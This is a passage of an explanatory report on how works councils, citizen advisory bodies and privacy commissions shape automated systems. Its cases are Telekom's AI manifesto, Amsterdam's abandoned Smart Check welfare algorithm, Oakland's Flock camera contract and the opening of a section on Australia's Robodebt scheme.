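In October 2022 Telekom's group works council and management signed an "AI Manifesto". Under it, employees must know when they are dealing with a learning machine, and only a human may draw conclusions with significant consequences for them. Employees can ask for a review of a machine's conclusions that affect them. The company may not use AI to analyse or influence employees' emotions. Management must tell the council early on about a system's data sources, model and testing plans, and the council can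 demand an extra check if it suspects misuse. A joint expert group helps develop the methods for assessing risk. According to Haipeter and colleagues, Telekom's newer IT agreements also give the council a veto.

These rights are detailed, and several go beyond what the law requires. But the researchers chose Telekom because its council was unusually active, and they relied heavily on interviews with the people who had negotiated the rules. Three of the four researchers work at a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The case is good evidence that a strong council can win such terms, but much weaker evidence that Telekom's AI systems treat employees better as a result.

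A review of earlier research suggests that Telekom is an exception, and that most works councils react to digital projects and try to limit the damage. Councils in smaller firms often lack the time and technical knowledge to do more. Outside help makes some difference. In a union project called Arbeit 2020, consultants and union officials held up to ten workshops per site at nearly 100 companies, which led to about 20 agreements. Most of these gave councils a right to take part in later projects but left the substance open.

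### Robots, job losses and productivity

The best evidence comparing workplaces with and without a works council concerns industrial robots, not AI. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired production workers in these plants with workers in plants that had never used robots. Paired workers had the same sex, type of occupation, industry and council status at their plant, and similar wages, experience and plant size. The sample contained 17,721 workers in 718 plants. The researchers then compared how much the arrival of robots changed workers' prospects in plants with and without a council.

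In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their job at the plant after robots arrived than their counterparts in plants without robots. Workers without a council saw no such gain. For comparison, about 12% of production workers had left their plant after three years. Councils also seem to have prevented wage cuts for people in routine manual jobs, whose pay was around 3.5% higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain in the likelihood of having any job, at the plant or elsewhere, was largest for workers aged 55 and over, at about 2 percentage points.

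Works councils improved job security mainly where workers were easy to replace. Where labour was scarce, employers had good reason to keep their workers even without a council.

The 4-point estimate is causal only if plants with and without a council would otherwise have responded to robots in the same way. The matching makes this more plausible, and the result persisted when Findeisen and colleagues controlled for plant size and other investments. But councils were not assigned at random, and a workforce organised enough to elect one may differ from others in ways the data do not capture.

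The findings on productivity are weaker, and Findeisen and colleagues present them as descriptive. Before the robots arrived, value added per worker was about 0.11 log points higher in plants with a council, a gap that could be due to chance. Afterwards, the gap was 0.26 log points, or about 30%. The gap in the share of workers receiving training rose from 5 percentage points to almost 15 during the changeover, then fell back to 7. Perhaps councils push companies towards better investments, as the researchers suggest, but well-run plants might also be more likely both to have a council and to choose good robots.

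It is hard to know how much of this carries over to AI. A robot is a large, visible purchase that mostly affects production workers. An AI tool may arrive as a cheap subscription or an update to existing software, so the council has less warning and less time to negotiate over jobs.

### The employers' complaint

In September 2026 Germany's national employers' federation, the BDA, complained that co-determination dangerously slows the introduction of new work equipment. It asked for deadlines and for employers to be allowed to make provisional decisions alone in urgent cases, without waiting for a conciliation committee. The union IG Metall replied that works councils protect employees' health and rights and that the law should strengthen them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). The governing coalition also wants companies to be able to introduce AI faster and has asked both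 sides for proposals. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that by December the two sides had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination.

The complaint has some substance. Covington, which advises employers, warns that conciliation often delays projects substantially, and a company that has already paid for software loses money while it waits. But Findeisen and colleagues found no sign that plants with councils were less likely to adopt robots, and AI use among the Weizenbaum companies, which all have councils, rose from 50% to 62% in one year. Neither study measured delays, so delays of several months remain possible.

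Employers cause some of the delay. If only about a third of councils take part in planning, many of the others first hear of a system just before its launch, when they can influence it only by delaying it. Deadlines for both sides would deal with this without weakening the council much, provided that they start to run only once the employer has handed over the documents. Letting employers decide alone in the meantime would do more harm with monitoring software, because a later ruling cannot undo months of managers reading everyone's ratings.

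### Close to management, far from everyone else

Critics on the other side worry that councils become too friendly with management. Full-time members may spend years in meetings with managers, and their jobs depend on the company doing well. The Act forbids employers to favour or punish council members, but it can't prevent members from gradually adopting management's point of view. Haipeter and colleagues cite research in which councils accepted digital technology and the job cuts that come with it as necessary for competitiveness, and bargained only over the terms.

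The Weizenbaum surveys found that in 2025, 40% of council members thought employees' acceptance of AI was high, compared with 25% of managers. This could be a mild sign that council members have come to like systems they helped to introduce, or they may simply know their colleagues better. The surveys did not ask employees directly, so they cannot show which explanation is right. If employees are dissatisfied with their council, they can elect different members, which a bank's loan applicants cannot do.

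That remedy does not help people outside the workforce, such as job applicants. About 11% of the companies in the 2025 survey used AI for a first screening of applications. Under section 95, an employer needs the council's consent to guidelines for selecting staff, including those that involve AI, so a council could insist that a person reads every application the software rejects. The council would be acting as a proxy for applicants, who have no vote unless they are hired. Their interests may also conflict with those of the employees who elect the council. In the robot study, total employment developed in much the same way in plants with and without a council. Plants with a council kept more of their existing workers and hired significantly fewer new ones, so the existing workers' extra security came partly at the expense of people who might have been hired.

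Customers have even less representation, because nobody in the negotiations is responsible for arguing for them. The call centre software records customers as well as staff. The council might want transcripts deleted within days so that managers cannot search them for mistakes, while a customer who was promised a refund on the phone would want the company to keep the transcript.

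## Amsterdam's Participation Council and the welfare algorithm

Until 2024, a Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) advised the city of Amsterdam on behalf of people on social assistance. In March 2022 it told the city to stop work on Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), an algorithm that picked out benefit applications for investigation. The city tested Smart Check on real applicants anyway, then dropped it in November 2023. City staff and the journalists who investigated the project disagree about how much the council mattered.

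### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker can pass a doubtful application to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The applicant may have to wait for the money during the investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

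City staff began designing Smart Check in 2019 to make the caseworker's first decision. They wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share uncovering real errors. One internal document projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who are overpaid may have to return the money. The staff also wanted to avoid repeating a recent scandal in which the national government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. That scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021.

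The model used 15 data points on each applicant. According to *Researchworthiness*, its public entry in the Algorithm Register, address and housing data came from the population register, while data on income, assets and earlier benefits came from the city's own files. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic origin. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) explains that the model scored each characteristic separately and added up the scores, so staff could see what raised an applicant's total. Smart Check could not refuse an application, but it could place an applicant under suspicion. An employee then checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

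The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn caseworkers' old mistakes along with their good judgements. The sample also had an unusually high share of cases labelled "investigation worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that these made up more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

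### The advice to stop

Dutch law requires cities to let people on social assistance, or their representatives, advise on benefits policy at an early stage, even when the city hasn't asked for advice. Amsterdam's Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and delegates of interest groups. The city paid members an allowance. One long-serving member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s.

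A council like this rarely hears about an algorithm early enough to influence it. Kersing's *The Digital Welfare State* describes earlier research in which Dutch cities neither informed benefit recipients about data projects nor invited them to take part. Amsterdam did both. In late 2021, the Smart Check team explained to the council what the algorithm was for, which data it used, how the team had tested it for bias and how it would change caseworkers' jobs. Two more meetings followed.

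In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Open Research Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, gives the council's reasons. The model at that point included year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also thought the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and objected that the city was running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

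The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Their job was different from the council's, so they were not necessarily contradicting it. Van der Vliet told the journalists that the council wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

After the council's feedback, the team removed year of birth and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it did not stop the project. The council ended its involvement about six months after the first briefing.

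### Three per cent of 1,000 applications

The council wrote in its letter that around 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the algorithm "disproportionate". When irregularities are this rare, even a fairly accurate model flags many people who have done nothing wrong.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 30 of the applications contain irregularities, and the model finds 24 of those 30. The table shows what happens at three assumed error rates, none of them measured in Amsterdam.

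| Share of correct applications wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Irregular applications flagged | Innocent people as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| 5% | 49 | 24 | 67% |
| 10% | 97 | 24 | 80% |

At a 10% error rate, the city would flag four innocent people for every irregular application it found. Innocent people would be a minority of those flagged only if the model wrongly flagged fewer than about 2.5% of correct applications. In the city's test data, the model's first version wrongly flagged 26% of Dutch applicants with correct applications and 44% of non-Dutch ones, which would mean roughly 250 to 430 innocent people in the example. Those rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the test data came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious.

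One weakness of the calculation as an argument against Smart Check is that the 3% refers only to fraud, while the model also looked for honest mistakes, which are presumably more common. If 10% of applications contained irregularities, a model with a 5% error rate would flag 45 innocent people and 80 irregular applications, which is much easier to defend.

The other weakness is that the argument applies to caseworkers too. If they flag 70 of the 1,000 applications, at least 40 of those applicants (57%) are innocent, even if caseworkers catch all 30 irregular applications. This fits the city's own admission that more than half of investigations find nothing. The council's argument is therefore about how much checking is acceptable when few people cheat, whoever does the checking.

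### Bias tests and the pilot

The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. In May 2022 it ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

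The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had merited investigation and more weight to those whose files had not. This removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened other gaps. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse after the change. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable because when two groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, a model that evens out one measure of fairness will usually be uneven on another. Someone therefore has to decide which unfairness matters most. The city's staff made that choice without the Participation Council, which had already withdrawn.

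The live pilot ran in 2023, from April to August according to the city, April to July according to the register, and June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

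Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Open Research Amsterdam reports that it seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, with almost no change in the likelihood that one would find a problem. If both of its findings are right, more people must have been investigated without a problem being found. The city may mean that false positives fell slightly as a share of those flagged, which could happen even as their number rose. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it published its method and data, although city staff ran the tests for it. It also thinks the city could have fixed the over-flagging by raising the score needed for a flag, though the reversed bias was harder to explain.

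### How the project ended

Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and former head of a digital rights group, had been advising the city on its AI systems. After reading the Smart Check plans in February 2023, he warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, exposed to bias that would be hard to detect. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify that risk.

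Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

The final evaluation then went to a committee of the elected city council. The city's account dates this to February 2023, which cannot be right because the pilot had not begun. Meuwese and colleagues cite the committee's meeting of 14 February 2024. After a technical session in March, the city council agreed on 17 April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the model further. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, but this also appears to be a mistake, since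 Lighthouse's own methodology page gives November 2023.

The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose choices its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet said the council had always maintained that the old process discriminated. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

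### Whether the council changed anything

The city says that participation "played a crucial role" in development, and that elected councillors' concerns, which matched the Participation Council's, led to the end of the project. The journalists say the city listened to the Participation Council on details but pushed ahead despite its main advice. Both accounts are partly right because they concern different decisions.

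There is good evidence that the council influenced the algorithm's design. The plan included year of birth, and the team removed it after the council objected. Both accounts attribute the removal to the council's feedback. The team was trying to build a fair model and might have dropped age eventually, but the council at least made the team consider the question sooner.

However, the evidence suggests that the council's advice did not cause the city to stop the project. Twenty months passed between the advice and the alderman's announcement, during which the city ran the experiment the council had opposed. The alderman cited the risk of discrimination, which the pilot had failed to rule out. He later said that if he had gone on with a biased algorithm, other parties "would have rightly criticized me". De Zwart's recommendation, a few weeks before the decision, is another possible cause. The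 council's letter may have made the project harder to defend politically, but no one involved has said that it changed their mind. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart Check despite the council's objection.

The council predicted the outcome more than it caused it, and its prediction was only roughly right. It had warned about bias, singling out age, but the pilot's bias involved gender and nationality. De Koning doubts that the council would ever have approved any version, and van der Vliet's recollection that "everyone was against it" from the start supports him. This makes the council less useful for comparing versions, but it doesn't make the objection wrong, since someone can reasonably oppose being scored at all.

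A successful pilot would not have answered the council's other two objections. Better error rates would have made the checks more proportionate, but would not have settled whether the city should use so much personal data to look for so little fraud, or who should decide that. Meuwese and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the city's documentation. The city documented which variables the team used and why, but not why it needed machine learning or whether it had considered simpler rules.

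The developers could delete a variable, but they had no authority to decide whether Amsterdam should score benefit applicants. Elected councillors had that authority, at least politically. They learned of the project only in March 2023, a year after the advice, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. The city council had no vote before the pilot, whereas Oakland, California, requires its council to hear a privacy commission's advice before voting on surveillance technology. The recommendation to stop in Amsterdam therefore went to people who could only turn it into a list of improvements.

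By withdrawing, the council also gave up the chance to press the city to set out in advance which results would end the pilot, or to argue about the effect on parents. But staying would have lent support to a project it wanted stopped, and the city has claimed some of that support anyway. In its list of examples of citizen participation in AI, Open Research Amsterdam credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", without mentioning that the input included advice to stop.

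### Abolition and replacement

On 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council. The city council agreed on 24 January 2024, so the body that had opposed Smart Check no longer existed when elected councillors discussed the pilot's evaluation. There is no evidence that Smart Check was the reason, although the timing looks bad. In its repeal decision, the municipality wrote that an evaluation had found the Participation Council system was not working properly, but it did not explain what was wrong (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It planned to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients in the meantime. National law calls for a local ordinance on such participation, and Amsterdam went without one for a year.

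The successor, an advisory council on the Participation Act, has 6 to 12 members. Its rules are in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), which the city council adopted on 29 January 2025. Like the old council, the advisory council can give advice without being asked. The executive must give it information in time and expressly weigh any advice that arrives by the deadline, normally six weeks after a request. The executive may still reject the advice, and the ordinance does not require it to publish its reasons.

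The new council depends heavily on the executive, which appoints the members and the chair and can remove a member for poor performance or "other weighty reasons". City staff also draft the advice, following the council's wishes. This helps volunteers with little time, but it could make a blunt recommendation harder to write. In October 2025 the city also opened seats to people who, in the executive's judgement, have relevant experience, expertise or ties to benefit recipients. The amendment is meant to keep at least six seats for recipients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

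Former members of the Participation Council cannot join the new council. The city says it wants to give other people a turn, and the same limit will apply to the new members after two three-year terms. If the city proposes another algorithm, nobody on the new council will have attended the Smart Check meetings.

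## Oakland's privacy commission and police cameras

In Oakland, California, the city council must consider the advice of the volunteer Privacy Advisory Commission before it can approve new surveillance technology. The commission advises the elected politicians who make the decision, unlike Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose advice to stop went to city staff. In October 2025 the commission recommended that the council reject a new policy for police cameras. The council approved the policy anyway in December, with conditions.

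### Origins and procedure

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, trace the commission to a campaign by residents against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub at the Port of Oakland. The city established the commission by ordinance in January 2016. It later adopted a surveillance ordinance, which the council amended in 2021. By then, 25 American jurisdictions had a similar law. The campaigners also wrote guidance that the city incorporated into its official privacy principles, including a line that accountability "requires more than serving as a passive receptacle for feedback".

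When the police want a new kind of camera, they first write a use policy that covers what the cameras are for, who may see the recordings and which outside agencies may receive them. The commission discusses the policy in public and votes on a recommendation, which is only advisory. Before approving the cameras, the city council must consider that recommendation and decide that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that the city is safeguarding civil rights and liberties.

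Once the cameras are in use, the police must report on them every year. The November *Meeting Agenda* (2025) of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission includes a report of this kind on a search engine for police records. It covers complaints, audits, breaches, results, costs, how often officers used the tool and which agencies received data. A report must also give the race of the people the technology affected, unless the commission waives this requirement. The commission can then recommend that the city continue, stop or change the policy, and the council decides whether to keep the technology.

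People can sue the city if it breaks the ordinance. The organisers behind the law immediately saw its exception for emergencies, or "exigent circumstances", as a loophole.

### The police proposal and the case for it

The Atlanta company Flock Safety makes cameras that read the licence plates of passing vehicles and store the results in a database that police can search. In 2024 the California Highway Patrol had Flock install 480 of these cameras in Oakland and on nearby highways, and the Oakland police signed a three-year agreement to use the data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025).

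In 2025 the police asked for their own two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock. According to Local News Matters, a regional news site, the police would keep about 290 plate readers and add 40 cameras that can turn and zoom. Residents and businesses could volunteer live feeds from their own security cameras. Flock would hold the data from all of these for 30 days in one cloud database, which the police considered an advantage and critics considered the main danger.

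The police argued that they were short of staff, with 509 sworn officers when a study for the city had recommended 877. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told the council that plate data had led to 98 arrests since July 2024 and had helped officers recover 32 vehicles and 29 guns. Monthly carjackings had fallen from 40 before the cameras to 24 afterwards, and homicides had fallen from 104 in 2023 to 55 in 2025, although the police gave the 2025 figure before the year was over.

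Many supporters of the cameras came from groups that suffer most from crime. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) says they included the Oakland branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and the Chinatown Chamber of Commerce. Citing police data, the company adds that 96% of homicide victims in the first nine months of 2025 were people of colour. KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate* reports that Abu Baker, whose son's killer the police never identified, told councillors the cameras might have helped. Baker is as much an affected person as a driver whose movements the police can look up. The ordinance calls for the commission to weigh benefits as well as costs, but a body with privacy in its name will probably attract more people who worry about the cameras than people who want them.

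It is hard to say how much the cameras contributed to the fall in crime, because a violence prevention programme called Ceasefire was running at the same time and nobody compared Oakland with a similar city that had no cameras. Ninety-eight arrests in about 17 months is fewer than six a month, so most of the claimed effect would have to come from deterrence. The police argue that it does, and they could be right.

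Opponents worried mainly about who could search the cameras' data. Oakland is a sanctuary city, which limits its cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, and California law bars police from giving plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies. But Oakland's police shared theirs with 80 other agencies in the state. In July 2025 a news organisation reported that someone had used Oakland's data to answer requests from the FBI and from ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Urquiza called the report misleading or false, saying that a highway patrol officer with lawful access to the data had broken state law by answering the request and that the patrol had disciplined the officer. By his account, Oakland's police did not share the data directly with federal agencies, but it can still reach them through a third party, as immigrants in the city had reason to fear.

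### Three votes in ten weeks

The camera policy was on the agenda of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) in May and again in September, when the commission also had an item on license plate data and ICE. In October the commission voted 4–2 to recommend that the council not adopt the policy, which the police needed before they could connect private cameras, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Briefly's *Oakland council committee rejects Flock surveillance camera expansion* reports that the commission cited Flock's history of giving federal agencies access and the risks to immigrants and people seeking abortions.

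Although the vote had gone against the police, two members, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards because they objected to a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in both the commission and the council. On 17 November Hofer, a former chair, sued the city, alleging that the police had broken their own rules against giving agencies outside California access to Flock data.

The next evening the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2, with Charlene Wang and Ken Houston in favour and Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown against. More than 100 people had signed up to speak, and Oakland North reports that the vast majority opposed the contract. The tie meant the proposal failed. Many people expected it to return to the same committee in amended form, but the Rules and Legislation Committee sent it straight to the full council. On 16 December, after 145 people had spoken, the council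 approved it 7–1, with only Fife against, Local News Matters reports.

The council did not have to accept the commission's advice, and its elected members had a better claim to speak for Oakland than the commissioners did. Houston said that business owners and residents across the city had asked for the cameras. Janani Ramachandran, a self-described former sceptic, said that "we really need this". Neither explained why the commission was wrong about Flock. The ordinance's test of costs and benefits is loose enough that a council majority can nearly always declare it met.

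### Where the conditions came from

Wang and Brown proposed the amendments that the council adopted. According to Local News Matters, the amendments added safeguards against sharing data outside California and required five independent compliance audits over the two-year contract. Particle.news' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network* also lists bans on sharing data with immigration authorities or for other states' investigations into reproductive or gender-affirming care, a "two-key" approval for any new data-sharing, and a new call for bids within 18 months. It describes the audits as quarterly, which would mean eight over two years, but the figure of five is probably more reliable because Particle.news is an aggregator.

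The limits on sharing are most clearly connected to the commission, because they address the dangers it named in October. But a coalition that included the ACLU of Northern California (2025) raised them too, objecting in a letter about the contract that Oakland's plate data had reached ICE. State law already prohibited much of what the amendments prohibit, so the commission may have helped bring about a rule that largely existed already.

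The source of the audits is harder to trace. In November a resident wrote to the City of Oakland asking for annual independent audits of the vendor, and for the police to suspend all plate reading if a federal agency gained access without a court order. The council adopted audits, but neither news account mentions a suspension rule. The accounts also don't connect the approval rule or the new call for bids to the commission, though a commission that distrusted Flock would presumably welcome a chance to replace it.

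The committee's tie may have mattered more than the commission's vote. Brown opposed the contract in November, then co-wrote the amendments and voted for it in December. Wang had supported it from the start and needed another vote to get it through the committee. This looks like an ordinary political bargain, in which one councillor's refusal led to the safeguards. The commission could still have influenced Brown, and its objection did reach at least one supporter of the cameras, a resident who wrote to the city mentioning the commission's concern about trusting Flock and asking for strict limits on data-sharing.

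The commission probably contributed to the limits on sharing. The evidence includes a dated plan, an objection and a changed plan, but no explanation from Wang or Brown that mentions the objection. There is little basis for crediting the commission with the rest, and it had recommended rejecting the policy rather than improving it.

A more certain effect of the ordinance was that the police had to publish a policy and defend it before the council voted, so opponents had months to organise and Hofer had written rules to cite in court.

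### An approved contract that nobody signed

Eight months after the vote, the city still had not signed the contract. The Oakland Observer, a local news site, confirmed this with the police, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 24 August 2026). The police had therefore not added the 40 new cameras or connected private ones. They were probably still using the plate readers under their agreement with the highway patrol, which runs until 2027.

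The Observer's reporting did not establish why the contract remained unsigned. One theory was that the city was waiting for pending litigation to end, and another was that Flock would not put its public promises in writing. If the first is correct, a lawsuit may have delayed the expansion far longer than the commission's vote did.

The delay also affects the safeguards, because the council planned the audits for the term of the contract and they have probably not begun. The existing cameras recorded about 638 million plates in 2025, or roughly 6,000 per camera per day. In a 2020 memo, the police said that less than 0.1% of scans matched a vehicle of interest. That figure comes from older equipment, but if it is still roughly right, almost all of the records are of people nobody was looking for.

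An audit could change the decision. Nearby Mountain View ended its Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its data without the police department's knowledge. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's July *Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes an item on similar allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had gained access to Flock data in violation of state law.

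In the same month, a council committee had to consider whether the city should keep using its plate readers and other police technologies. The police also wanted to change the policy on plate data, and had told the commission in June that the change would let them share data about illegal dumping with the public works department and the city attorney. One resident who commented on the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports* described a wider change that would also let officers search the database in cases involving reckless driving, illegal street races and welfare checks. The resident warned that a tool introduced for a narrow purpose keeps gaining uses until it covers almost everything.

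By November 2026, dozens of cities and counties had dropped Flock, according to Morano's *Fresno drops Flock. Who will they work with instead?* (2026). But Alameda County, which includes Oakland, voted 3 to 2 to extend its contract, according to KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension* (2026).

### Nine seats and no full-time staff

The seven district council members, the council's at-large member and the mayor each choose one of the commission's nine members, so the politicians who receive the advice also choose the advisers. They can weaken the commission by leaving a seat empty, whether or not they mean to. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) and *FINAL Meeting Minutes* (2024) show the District 5 seat vacant in October 2023 and August 2024, and it was vacant again or still in November 2025. In June 2026 the commission had only five members,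 the minimum it needs to hold a vote, so one absence would have cancelled the meeting.

The commission's members are volunteers without full-time staff to gather information from city departments, so they depend on the police for the facts they need to assess police work. In a 2021 lawsuit, the non-profit Secure Justice alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had violated the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena describe this as a lawsuit by the commission's chair. The right to sue is valuable, but when the commission has to go to court for a document, it will often have to vote before receiving it.

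The annual reports have gaps too. In 2024 officers ran 204,750 searches in the records search engine, and the police did not audit them internally. The police also asked the commission to waive the requirement to report race, because they would have had to check tens of thousands of searches by hand. They had heard of no complaints, but people rarely complain about searches they don't know about. The report was on the commission's agenda in September 2025 and again in November, ten months after the year it covered had ended.

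The commission's conduct in 2026 raises the question of capture. On 4 June it voted 5–0 to send the 2025 plate reader report to the council with a favourable recommendation, finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the city was safeguarding civil liberties. In the same vote, it backed the policy change and asked the police to report on its results. According to the draft minutes, six other reports also passed 5–0 that evening, five of them without recorded discussion. Weeks later, many residents wrote to the council strongly opposing the cameras. By then, two of the commission's critics had resigned.

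A captured board would show these signs, but they could also have innocent explanations. The October vote was about expanding the network and the June vote was about the existing readers, and a reasonable person could accept the readers while opposing the expansion. People who write to a council about surveillance are also not typical residents. And the commission was still willing to refuse a police request. In April, according to Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June, it approved the report on the search engine only after removing a request to switch to a new vendor, and it insisted that any new vendor follow the existing policy. The evidence does not establish capture, but the commission should have explained more fully its 5–0 finding that the city was safeguarding civil liberties, because allegations about data reaching ICE were still unresolved.

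### What official documents leave out

Pandey and Saxena have a more general theory of why public participation changes so little. Agencies can account only for participation they have recorded, and they decide in advance what to record, such as attendance figures, numbers of meetings and coded feedback. A request for better data security fits these categories, but a demand not to use the system at all is either left out of the record or reduced to one preference among many. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and argue that it occurs even when officials are sincere.

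The two researchers tested the idea on 22 documents about three American projects, eight from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and seven each from Detroit and Oakland. Both coded every document. They noted whether affected people appeared as speakers, which words described their contribution and the decision, and how prominently they were placed. They also looked for things people had said elsewhere that the document omitted.

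Since 2016 Allegheny County has used a tool that scores families when someone calls its hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. But the participants named in an evaluation were officials, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families appear in the documents only as the people whose data the tool uses. Presenters at the meetings explained that the county already owned these data, which did not answer the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. An ethics review for the county focused on whether the tool was the most accurate one available.

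Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance now requires a hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. It too has an exception for emergencies, and the police decide what counts as one.

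Pandey and Saxena consider Oakland a partial escape from the trap because the law requires approval before the city acquires a technology, the commission is independent of the police, and the department must justify its request and report every year. They argue that all four conditions came from political organising outside the police department, and that better-run workshops could not have produced them.

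The comparison is useful, but it does not prove as much as they claim. They chose each city to illustrate a different part of the argument, so the three cases cannot show how common the pattern is. They settled disagreements about coding by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed. Their main evidence on the Detroit vote is a radio station's report, which contains quotations selected by a journalist, rather than the city's record. That report also quotes Petty's objection. The council heard it and voted the other way, which is a different problem from losing it from the written record.

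The same is true of the Flock case, which the study does not cover because its Oakland documents end in 2024. The commission formally recommended that the council not adopt the policy, and the city's website displays residents' demands to remove every camera. These objections remained on the record but did not stop the council. Oakland's experience therefore supports the claim that outside legal power matters more than better consultation, but it weakens the claim that official records filter out the most threatening objections.

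Documents also rarely record why someone changed their mind, which limits any attempt to trace the December conditions too. An advocacy group may have raised the objections of the families missing from Allegheny's documents, in comments nobody wrote down. In Oakland, an interview with Rowena Brown about what changed between November and December would reveal more about the commission's influence than another year of minutes.

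## Australia's ombudsman and the Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to demand money from current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, examined the system in early 2017 in response to complaints. In the resulting report, the Ombudsman asked for clearer letters and better help for the public but did not say whether the debts were lawful, and Robodebt continued for another two and a half years. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times.

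Robodebt applied fixed rules and used no machine learning. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied it for the Royal Commission, called it a "relatively basic" system that could not learn from its mistakes, according to The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman*. The case is still relevant to AI because the people it harmed were in the same position as people whom a model scores wrongly. They received a computer's decision without knowing how it was made, and for most of them a complaint was the only practical way to challenge the system.

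### How averaging created false debts

Centrelink, the welfare agency within the Department of Human Services, pays benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earns in that fortnight. Tax records show only what each employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

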